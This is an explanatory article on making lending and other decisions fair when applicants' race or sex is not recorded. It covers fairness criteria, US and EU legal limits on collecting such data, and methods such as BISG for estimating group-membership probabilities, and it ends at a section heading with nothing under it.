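# Fairness without recorded group membership: adjusting decisions with estimated group probabilities

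## What does it mean to make decisions fair without knowing anyone's group?

Group fairness requires a decision procedure to have equal acceptance rates, or equal error rates, across groups such as races or sexes. Lenders, employers and hospitals now base many decisions on statistical models, and machine-learning researchers have developed many ways to correct a model whose decisions favour one group over another. Most of these corrections require knowing which group each person belongs to. Often the organisation doesn't have this information, because the applicant never gave it or because law or privacy kept the organisation from asking. A second model can then use what the organisation does know to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, and the decision rule can use that probability in place of the recorded group.

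### From a score to a decision

Suppose a lender is deciding on a loan application. Let x be everything on the form (income, debts, years in the current job), and let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. The lender doesn't know Y yet, but it can use a model fitted to old loans to estimate P(Y=1|x), the share of people with form x who repay. This estimate is called the outcome score.

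The lender still has to accept or reject each applicant, usually by accepting everyone whose score is above a threshold. If turning away a good borrower costs as much as lending to a bad one, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest expected mistakes, a standard result explained in the textbook chapter *Classification*. If bad loans cost more, the threshold goes up. Ŷ denotes the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance.

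During training, the lender fits the model to past cases whose outcomes are known. At test time, the lender applies the trained model to a new person. Test time includes every real decision, not only trial runs, and some authors call it "inference time" or "prediction time". The outcome Y is always available in training but missing at test time. The same is often true of the sensitive attribute A, the characteristic, such as race or sex, across which the lender wants its decisions to be fair.

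### Three criteria

Call the two groups a and b. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who truly qualify, here those who would repay, and requires that the lender accept them at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1)

Equalized odds extends the same demand to people who would not repay. The true positive rate (the share of good borrowers who get a loan) and the false positive rate (the share of bad borrowers who get one) must both match:

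P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Real decisions almost never satisfy any of the three criteria exactly, so people compute the gap between the two sides and set a tolerance for it. Equalized odds has two gaps, and Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023) use the larger one in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*.

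Researchers disagree about which criterion to use. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity forbids lending to exactly the people who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat Y as a measure of merit, but *Classification* reports the objection that Y often reflects existing injustice, in which case equalizing error rates with respect to it does little good.

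The criteria also differ in the data needed to check them, which matters when group membership isn't recorded. Checking demographic parity requires the decision and the group for the same people. Checking either of the others also requires the true outcome for those people, and data with all three is much harder to get.

### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Leaving A out of the model is known as "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". Hardt and colleagues call it ineffective because of "redundant encodings", ways of predicting A from the other features.

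The individual clues can be weak. *Classification* gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which in the United States was correlated with being female, but far too weakly to reveal anyone's gender. A browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they make a fairly accurate classifier. Some single features are strong enough on their own. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), an employee of the online lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as seemingly neutral inputs that can carry the same information as the attribute. Sharma adds that averages can hide the problem. For example, a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it reveals little about the group overall, but it identifies those few as members with certainty, and a sufficiently flexible model can split on that value.

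How well group membership can be predicted after it is deleted depends on the data. In a Taiwanese dataset on credit card default, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, predicted gender from the remaining columns with an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.65 means that the remaining columns, mostly marital status, age and credit limit, still contain some information about gender, but not enough to identify with any confidence who is a woman. By contrast, researchers have predicted gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

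A gap can also arise without this kind of leakage, because any feature that helps predict repayment and is distributed differently in the two groups will push their acceptance rates apart.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a US platform whose model excludes race and gender. If the platform had priced every loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should have earned about the same. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same variables, again without race or gender. They found that it overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk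 of lending to Black borrowers.

So the errors favoured Black borrowers and men, which most people would not expect. This finding is limited because the gaps are in pricing and profit, not in who got a loan, and because the platform did not record race or gender, so the groups in the audit are estimates made from names. Still, it is decent evidence that a model's errors can favour some groups even when its data does not record group membership, and that the direction of the error is hard to predict without measuring it.

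### Four types of applicant

In a small example, a lender has 400 applicants of four types, 100 of each, and applicants of the same type have identical forms. For each type, the lender knows the probability of repaying and the group-membership probability, P(A|x), which is the chance that a person with that form belongs to group b rather than group a. Both sets of probabilities are exactly right, so a probability of 0.8 means 80 people in the hundred.

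| Type | Probability of repaying | Probability of belonging to b | Members of b | Members of a | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | Accept |
| All | | | 200 | 200 | |

Accepting everyone above 0.5 means accepting types 3 and 4. That includes 40 + 20 = 60 of the 200 people in group b, or 30 percent, and 60 + 80 = 140 of the 200 people in group a, or 70 percent. The demographic parity gap is 40 percentage points.

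The lender based its decisions only on the repayment score and never used anyone's group. Its rule is right about 55 + 80 of the people it accepts and 70 + 55 of those it rejects, or 260 out of 400. No other rule based on these forms would be right more often. The gap arises because the types with low scores happen to contain more of group b.

The table is enough to work out demographic parity, but the other two criteria also depend on whether members of a and b repay equally often within each type. If they do, the lender accepts 38 of the 89 members of b who would repay (43 percent) and 97 of the 121 members of a who would repay (80 percent). Among those who would not repay, it accepts 20 percent of b and 54 percent of a. The rule then fails all three criteria by a wide margin.

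The same supposition illustrates Hardt and colleagues' complaint about demographic parity. A lender with perfect foresight would accept only the 121 people in a and the 89 in b who would repay, or 60.5 percent of a and 44.5 percent of b. These decisions would satisfy equalized odds completely but violate demographic parity, because the acceptance rates would differ by 16 percentage points.

### Where the group information is

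What the lender can do about the 40 points depends on where, if anywhere, someone has written down A.

In the simplest case, the lender has each new applicant's recorded group at test time and can use an attribute-aware rule, which takes that group as an input. Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction of this type that keeps the score and gives each group its own threshold. Setting the thresholds requires past data with scores, groups and outcomes together, but applying them requires only the new applicant's score and group. Chen and colleagues object that this is impractical wherever privacy protection makes the applicant's group inaccessible at test time.

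Or the lender may have the attribute only for a training or validation sample, perhaps because it surveyed past customers or some of them volunteered the information. Volunteered data can be incomplete. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 14 percent for teenage Meta users who share complete profiles. New applicants arrive without a recorded group, so the lender needs an attribute-blind rule, one that does not receive the recorded attribute at test time. But because the sample has x, A and Y for the same people, the lender can measure the gap in it, fit a correction, and check on held-back cases whether the correction worked.

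The hardest case is when nobody has ever recorded groups alongside outcomes. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, illustrate it with two tables. A row in the lender's table might show that someone with the surname Jones in ZIP code 94122 was approved and then defaulted. A separate table, built from census data, gives the racial make-up of people called Jones in that ZIP code, 47 percent of them White and 31 percent Asian or Pacific Islander. No identifier links individuals across the two tables, so the lender never learns the race of the Jones who defaulted. In a medical example, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, describe a public competition to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Dozens of radiologists labelled the images, but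 the competition included no patient's age, sex or race. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calls such separation between datasets common and realistic.

"Unaware" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. "Fairness through unawareness" means ignoring the attribute and hoping that this makes decisions fair. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) use "unaware" to mean only that the attribute is unavailable at test time, and their methods rely heavily on the probability of belonging to each group. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, call this setting "attribute-blind", which is less confusing, though a rule that is attribute-blind in their sense can still take account of groups.

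Other methods don't estimate group membership. Some, for example, give more weight during training to the cases the model handles worst. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) reviews these methods.

### Two models and a rule

An attribute-blind correction that uses estimated groups has three parts. The outcome model estimates P(Y=1|x), as before. The auxiliary model estimates P(A|x), and the lender trains it on whatever data include the attribute. A combined rule then uses both estimates to approve or reject a new applicant. In the four-type example, the outcome model produces the column of repayment probabilities, and the auxiliary model produces the column of probabilities of belonging to b. The correction lets the b column influence who gets a loan.

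Menon and Williamson published a version of this structure in 2018. As *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) describes it, they estimate the outcome probability, estimate the group probability from the same sample, and shift the first by an amount that depends on the second. Xian and Zhao follow the same order for a wider range of problems. They train the two predictors with off-the-shelf methods and no fairness constraint, then compute the weights that combine them. Because the outcome model does not change, the lender can add the correction to a system already in use.

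The fairness criterion determines what the auxiliary model must estimate. For demographic parity, it is the probability that an applicant belongs to b. For equal opportunity, the relevant group is "members of b who would repay". Xian and Zhao point out that nobody observes membership in this group at test time, even when the applicant's race is on the form, because repayment lies in the future. Attribute-aware rules like theirs therefore need to estimate this membership too. To train a model for this directly, the lender needs a sample with groups and outcomes for the same people. With two unconnected tables like those of Kallus and colleagues, the lender can still fit an outcome model on one and an auxiliary model for race on the other, but it has no real people on whom to check how the combined rule affects the gap.

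## Why is the group often unknown when the decision is made?

In most American lending, the group is missing because asking for it is illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) rules for carrying out the act, keeps most of those traits off the application form. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire about" the sex, race, color, religion or national origin of an applicant or anyone else in connection with a credit transaction. This makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate on those traits, but also harder for the bank to tell whether its model turns down one group more often.

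### Exceptions to the American ban

Home loans are the largest exception. When a loan is secured by the applicant's home, the lender generally has to ask about group membership so that regulators can monitor its decisions. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also requires many mortgage lenders to report the answers. Car loans, credit cards and personal loans, such as those that Coots and colleagues audited, have no such requirement.

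Small-business loans will soon join the exception, because a rule that the CFPB narrowed in 2026 will require lenders to ask for the ethnicity, race and sex of a business's main owners. The rule took effect on June 30, 2026, but lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the rule keeps a "firewall" between these answers and the people who decide on the loan, so the owner's race will be on file but unavailable when the decision is made.

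A lender may also ask as part of a self-test, a study of its own compliance with the act. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it wants the information to monitor its compliance, and that it may not hold an answer or a refusal against them. It must also tell them if it plans to fill in blanks from their appearance or surname, which means that a recorded race can be an employee's guess.

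The remaining exceptions are narrow. A court or an enforcement agency can order a lender to collect the information, and an application form may offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr. Lenders could also ask about race or sex for a special purpose credit program, which offers loans to a group that would otherwise not get them. Since the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect in July, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for their own such programs.

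### The European rule and its exception for bias

In the European Union, the group is often unknown because Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from collecting, storing or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data. These categories are race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. The same categories appear in Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

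The GDPR's list of special categories of data does not include sex or age. A European lender can follow the ordinary rules to record that an applicant is a woman, but it needs a specific exception to record that she is Roma. One exception is explicit consent, which is awkward to rely on when the applicant badly wants the loan and may not feel free to refuse. Another covers processing that a law authorises for reasons of "substantial public interest".

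The AI Act of 2024 used the public-interest route. Its Article 10(5) allowed the company that develops a high-risk AI system (the "provider") to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The permission did not cover a bank that bought such a system and used it on its customers (a "deployer"), or the developer of a system outside the high-risk list.

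The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which covers deployers as well as providers, and AI systems of every kind. The new article allows, but does not require, the newly included companies to look for possible bias if it would be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

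The conditions are the same as before, and they are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
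- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps those words.

The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It removed Article 10(5) six days before that provision was due to apply. Article 4a already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. Legislators wanted developers to be able to look for bias before those duties begin.

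A developer can meet the deletion condition much more easily with a temporary sample, used to measure a gap and fit a correction, than with a permanent file of every customer's ethnicity. A European lender that relies on Article 4a will therefore probably know the ethnicity of some past applicants but not of the next one, which limits the kind of correction it can build.

### Missing answers and unasked questions

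Even when lenders are allowed to ask applicants which group they belong to, applicants may not answer. The CFPB's 2023 small-business lending rule would have treated a low response rate as a sign that the lender was discouraging applicants from answering. The 2026 version drops this automatic inference, according to *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Lenders must still have reasonable procedures for getting answers, but they now have less reason to worry about missing ones.

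Blank fields shrink the sample and can also bias it, because the people who leave them blank may differ from the people who don't. In the four-type example, the lender accepts 60 of the 200 members of group b and 140 of the 200 members of group a. Suppose it asks everyone's group after deciding, and everyone answers except half of the rejected members of b. It then sees 60 acceptances among 130 known members of b, or 46 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates appears to be 24 points when it is really 40. A larger survey with the same pattern of nonresponse would have the same bias.

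Researchers often work with data from which someone else has removed information. Hospitals remove identifying details before releasing medical images, and the patient's sex and race are often removed too or were never attached, as in the pneumonia competition that Bharti and colleagues describe. The usual checklist for removing identifiers under US health privacy rules doesn't require hospitals to remove sex or race, but it does require them to remove names and street addresses, from which others might estimate race. Anyone who wants to estimate the group must then use the image or the remaining medical details.

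Companies also choose not to ask about group membership, even where no law prohibits it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes how the principle of collecting as little data as possible discourages them from asking. Firms also fear bad press, so many do nothing. A database of customers' ethnicity or religion can leak, and customers who see the question on a form may reasonably wonder why the company is asking. The paper cites a survey of industry professionals in which most respondents wanted tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic data.

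American lenders have a further reason for caution because a fairness test can produce evidence against them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, if a lender runs a self-test and fixes any likely violation it finds, regulators and applicants generally can't use the results to prove a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But this privilege covers only tests that create information the lender could not have derived from its own files, such as a survey of applicants or a trial with fictitious borrowers, so it excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files.

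The cheapest audit for most lenders is to estimate applicants' race from the surnames and addresses already on file, then compare approval rates across the estimated groups. The privilege would most likely not cover this audit because it uses only existing files. Another protection, such as attorney-client privilege, might apply, but a cautious legal department could well prefer not to run the audit.

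### How regulators tested decisions without the data

Regulators examining car loans or credit cards, like the lenders themselves, had no record of applicants' race or ethnicity. The CFPB's 2014 report, *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*, describes how its staff used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Staff could then look for differences in how a lender treated the estimated groups. They checked the estimates on mortgage applicants, whose race was on record.

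In the best-known case, the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally in December 2013 over higher interest mark-ups for minority borrowers. Ally had not recorded its borrowers' race, so the government estimated it.

The 2014 report explained what the bureau's own staff did. It never required lenders to use BISG, so there was no rule to repeal, although lenders that wanted to know what examiners would find had good reason to copy the method. The report has now lost most of its purpose. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau would stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact is the statistical search for neutral practices that burden one group more. Lawsuits in Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. seek to overturn that change.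 Estimates of group membership could still help show that a lender discriminated deliberately.

Colorado instead put the duty on companies. A 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits. The law does not require insurers to ask customers about those traits, so anyone testing for racial discrimination has to estimate customers' race.

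In 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation proposing such a test for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity with a version of BISG that also uses first names, then compare approval rates and premiums across the estimated groups, controlling for factors such as age and policy type. If they found a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or five percent in premiums, they would have to investigate which of their outside data caused it.

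Colorado's 2021 law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through these models and is in force, but the detailed quantitative test was still a draft in 2025. A separate regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023. It requires them to govern their models and document any testing for unfair discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe how to estimate race.

### Auditing a system and changing a decision

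The CFPB and Colorado used estimated group membership to examine a company's decisions, but neither told a company to use an estimated race in making them. These two uses need different information and affect people differently, though people often discuss them as if they were one.

An audit needs totals. To find the acceptance rate of group b, an auditor can start from the share of b among the people accepted:

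P(Ŷ=1 | A=b) = P(A=b | Ŷ=1) × P(Ŷ=1) / P(A=b)

In the four-type example, the lender accepts half of all applicants. Half of the applicants belong to b, as do 30 percent of those accepted. The formula correctly gives an acceptance rate for b of 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 30 percent, and the auditor doesn't need to know which accepted applicants belong to b.

Fabris and colleagues use "quantification", a family of methods that estimate how common a group is in a set of people without needing to label each person accurately. Two of the methods they tested measured the demographic parity gap precisely but were poor at identifying any individual's group. This protects privacy in an audit, because an employee who obtained the model would learn little about any particular customer.

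To adjust its decisions, the lender needs a group probability for each applicant before it decides, and that probability can change the result. For recorded answers, American rules already separate this use from checking for bias. Regulation B bars a lender from judging creditworthiness with information that it may collect only for a self-test, and the CFPB's official commentary allows no protected trait except age as a variable in a credit score. The European exception covers both "detection and correction" of bias, so it does not separate the two uses in the same way.

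Some corrections fall between an audit and a test-time adjustment. A lender could use estimated group membership to find a gap between groups, then retrain its model or drop a variable, without ever calculating a group probability for a new applicant. The estimates would still affect who gets a loan, but only through the changes to the model.

In the example, if the lender uses the estimated probabilities to accept type 2 in place of type 3, it accepts 80 members of b and 120 members of a, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. But 40 members of a gain loans because they are in type 2, and 40 members of b lose theirs because they are in type 3. An audit based on the same probabilities would have measured the gap correctly without changing any of those 80 decisions.

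## How is a group-membership probability estimated, and how accurate is it?

The four-type example took each applicant's probability of belonging to group b as given. A real lender has to estimate it, and the method depends on what data about groups exist. American regulators and lenders usually start from census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods. An organisation that knows the group of some past customers or patients can train a classifier on them. If nobody has recorded groups, an organisation can use a statistical model to find hidden clusters in the other columns and treat those as the groups.

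### Surname and place

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that BISG, the method the CFPB's examiners used, combines two older practices, guessing race from a surname and guessing it from an address. Some surnames are enough on their own for a good guess, but many common ones are much less informative. In the 2010 census, more than 98 percent of people named Xiong were Asian and almost 98 percent of people named Yoder were White, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017).

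For a person with surname s who lives in area g, BISG calculates the probability of each race r as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who are of race r. P(g | r) is the share of the country's race-r population that lives in area g. Dividing by the sum over all races makes the probabilities add up to 1.

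For example, a person named Williams might live in Birmingham, Alabama. In the surname table *last names*, which matches the 2010 census, 47.68 percent of people named Williams are Black. About 155,000 of Birmingham's 212,237 residents in 2010 were Black, which was about 0.4 percent of the country's 37.7 million Black people. The city's other 57,000 residents were only about 0.02 percent of the 271 million Americans who were not Black.

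| | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Williams | 47.68% | 52.32% |
| Share of the group's US population living in Birmingham | 0.412% | 0.021% |
| Product | 0.196% | 0.011% |
| Product divided by the sum | 94.7% | 5.3% |

The combined estimate, 95 percent, is higher than the estimate from the surname alone (48 percent) or the city alone (73 percent). Those two estimates are both far above the national share of 12 percent, so each is separate evidence that the person is Black. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood where 3 percent of residents are Black, the combined estimate would be 17 percent.

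The example merges everyone who isn't Black to keep the arithmetic short. A full calculation usually uses six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, and two or more races. It can also use smaller areas than a city. According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), matching people to ZIP codes provides most of the gain in accuracy, but matching them to census blocks works best.

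Multiplying the two shares is correct only if surname and place are independent given race. Among Black Americans, for example, people named Williams must be as likely to live in Birmingham as people with other surnames. The assumption often fails because the census categories are broad. Vietnamese and Korean Americans have different surnames and tend to live in different places, but both count as Asian. The formula uses figures for Asians as a whole, so it underestimates the probability that someone with a typically Vietnamese surname who lives in a Vietnamese neighbourhood is Asian.

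### Refinements

The most common extension adds the first name, as Colorado's draft insurance regulation does. For each race, it multiplies the BISG probability by the race's share of people with that first name, divides by the race's share of the national population, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This requires a table of first names by race, which the Census Bureau first published in April 2026. The Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers every name that occurs at least 100 times, about 53,600 first names and 156,600 surnames. The extension also assumes that first names and surnames are independent given race, which is doubtful for Asian Americans because different ethnic groups have their own typical pairings.

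Standard BISG treats the census counts as exact, but they contain errors. The census often undercounts minorities, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out. The Census Bureau's privacy protections also distort the name counts, so much that some are negative in the files for researchers. Errors matter most when a count is zero. If the table shows no Asian residents in a block, the multiplication gives everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, even someone with the surname Xiong.

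A fully Bayesian version from 2022 treats the census data as uncertain and adds names from the voter files of six Southern states. It improves accuracy, particularly for racial minorities, according to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026). *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) used this version to estimate the race of voters in Los Angeles, because California doesn't record race when people register to vote.

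Greengard and Gelman's *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) relaxes the assumption that surname and place are independent within each race. It adds a third table, the number of people with each surname in each place, which comes from voter files. The method starts with the ordinary BISG estimates and rescales them repeatedly until their totals match all three tables. Greengard and Gelman also found that ordinary BISG consistently has poor relative accuracy for small groups.

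Two newer versions handle names or groups that are not in the census tables. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses a language model to turn each name into a long list of numbers, with similar names getting similar numbers. A neural network trained on the census table can then estimate the racial make-up of surnames missing from that table. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the census surname table with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write.

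### Who the method gets wrong

When BISG assigns each person to their most likely race, it is wrong for 15.1 percent of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025). Calling everyone White would be wrong for about 40 percent, since roughly six in ten Florida voters are White.

Many of the errors classify minority people as White. Chasalow and colleagues assigned Florida voters to their most likely race and compared the resulting shares with voters' self-reported race. The White share was 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the White share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low.

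Shared surnames are one reason. About 71 percent of people named Smith are White and 23 percent are Black, so BISG rates a Black voter named Smith as more likely to be White than Black unless the neighbourhood has at least six Black residents for every ten White ones.

Errors also arise for the roughly 10 percent of Americans whose surnames are missing from the census table. For them, standard BISG substitutes the national racial make-up for the surname's. The surname then drops out of the formula, and the estimate is just the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. In a sample of two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, Dasanaike and Imai found that Hispanic voters were 31 percent of those with unlisted surnames but only 10 percent of those with listed ones. Asian voters were also overrepresented in the unlisted group. Immigrant communities have many surnames that are too rare nationally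 to reach the table's threshold of 100 people.

Dasanaike and Imai compared the average BISG probability of each race in a census tract, an area of a few thousand people, with that race's true share of the tract's voters. The table gives the average error for North Carolina in percentage points. The last column gives the error for a neural network that they trained on voters' full names.

| Group | All voters, BISG | Unlisted surnames, BISG | Unlisted surnames, full-name model |
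|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.2 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Black | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Hispanic | 4.5 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

The low figure for Asian voters in the first column is misleading because they make up only about 2 percent of the state's voters, so an error of 1.2 points is more than half of their share. The full-name model did not improve the estimates for Native Americans, who are not in the table. In Florida it did slightly worse than standard BISG for those with unlisted surnames.

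Errors also vary with income. Among voters with unlisted surnames, BISG was least accurate for White voters in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. This would be expected if the estimate relied only on the neighbourhood's racial make-up, because a Black voter in a wealthy, mostly White area would get a high probability of being White. The full-name model greatly reduced this pattern, and Dasanaike and Imai conclude that missing surnames explain much of it. But the test covers only voters with unlisted surnames, so it is weak evidence about other voters.

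### Training a classifier on recorded groups

An organisation that has recorded group membership for some people can train a classifier to predict it from their other data. The classifier's accuracy depends on what that data is. Sex, for example, can be predicted far more accurately from chest X-rays than from the Taiwanese credit data that Navya and colleagues studied. Bharti and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, and it misclassified the sex in only 2.3 percent of other images from the same collection.

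Most classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1. This score can be read as a probability of group membership only if it is calibrated. For example, 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 must belong to the group. Neither low error rates nor a high AUC guarantees calibration. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks people, so halving a set of calibrated scores would leave the AUC unchanged, even though every probability would then be half what it should be.

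One common cause of poor calibration is a training sample whose mix of groups differs from that of the people being scored. Suppose a lender trains on equal numbers from a and b, but only 10 percent of its applicants belong to b. In the training sample, a score of 0.8 for b means odds of 4 to 1. Applicants from a outnumber those from b by 9 to 1, so the odds fall to 4 to 9, and the correct probability is about 31 percent. This correction works only if, within each group, the features used for prediction have the same distribution in the training sample as among applicants.

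Chasalow and colleagues found a similar problem with their name lists. Their list of typical Asian surnames includes Lee, so a classifier trained to recognise names on the list gives Lee and similar names a high score. But most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The score measures how much a name resembles those on the list and doesn't reflect how few Florida voters are Asian. Chasalow and colleagues therefore use the scores only to sort names into clusters, then estimate the probabilities from how common each cluster is in areas with different racial make-ups.

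If a lender has a second sample with recorded groups, it can use that sample to correct the scores. It sorts people by score, finds the actual share of group members at each level, and replaces the score with that share. Isotonic regression, a standard method, does this without reversing the order of any two people. The second sample has to be separate from the first because a flexible model often looks better calibrated on its own training data than on new people.

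Calibration alone is also not enough. In the four-type example, a model that gave all 400 applicants a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, because 200 of them belong to b. But it would be useless for adjusting decisions, because it would not distinguish type 1, which is 80 percent b, from type 4, which is 20 percent b.

### Looking for groups that nobody recorded

In April 2026, statisticians at Cornell University proposed a method that needs no recorded groups. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, designed it for the family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. They assume that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, and that some columns, such as age and marital status, are distributed differently in each group. If p_k is the share of people in group k, and f_k(x) is how common the values x are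 within that group, then a person's probability of belonging to it is

P(A=k | x) = p_k f_k(x) / (the sum of p_j f_j(x) over all groups j)

BISG follows the same logic but takes its shares from the census. Here both p_k and f_k are unknown, so Lin and Booth estimate them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the groups' shares and distributions and uses the formula to calculate everyone's probabilities. Then it re-estimates the shares and distributions, counting a person with a probability of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a member. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

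The data do not always contain enough information for this. With one yes-or-no column and two groups, there are three unknowns: the size of the first group and the rate of "yes" in each group. The data provide only the overall rate of "yes", which many combinations of the unknowns could produce. Three such columns provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, but Lin and Booth warn that matching counts don't guarantee a unique answer; they only fail to rule one out.

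For accurate estimates, the groups must also differ widely on what is measured. In a simulation with three groups and one measurement that follows a bell curve, Lin and Booth calculated that the averages of neighbouring groups had to differ by at least 4.3 standard deviations to guarantee 95 percent accuracy. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by only about two standard deviations.

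Accuracy on real data was much lower. Lin and Booth's estimates had an AUC of 0.70 for gender in the Adult income dataset, 0.62 for race in the COMPAS criminal records, and 0.57 for gender in a set of heart recordings. In Adult, they used age, marital status and relationship status. The relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's gender, so 0.70 is a poor result. Nothing in the method directs it towards gender, and the clusters probably reflect marriage or age as well.

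Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, warn of this problem with clustering, since someone who wants fairness by race may get groups that correspond to gender. Their method relies on columns known to be related to the attribute. In Lin and Booth's comparison, it did better on Adult (AUC 0.76) and the heart recordings, but worse on COMPAS.

The way Lin and Booth choose the columns adds to the doubt. For yes-or-no outcomes, they try candidate columns separately and can pick the one whose estimated groups have the most similar outcomes. A random division of people would also tend to produce groups with similar outcomes. They acknowledge that their method measures fairness between estimated groups, so errors in the estimates may limit how well it protects the real groups.

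### When the population changes

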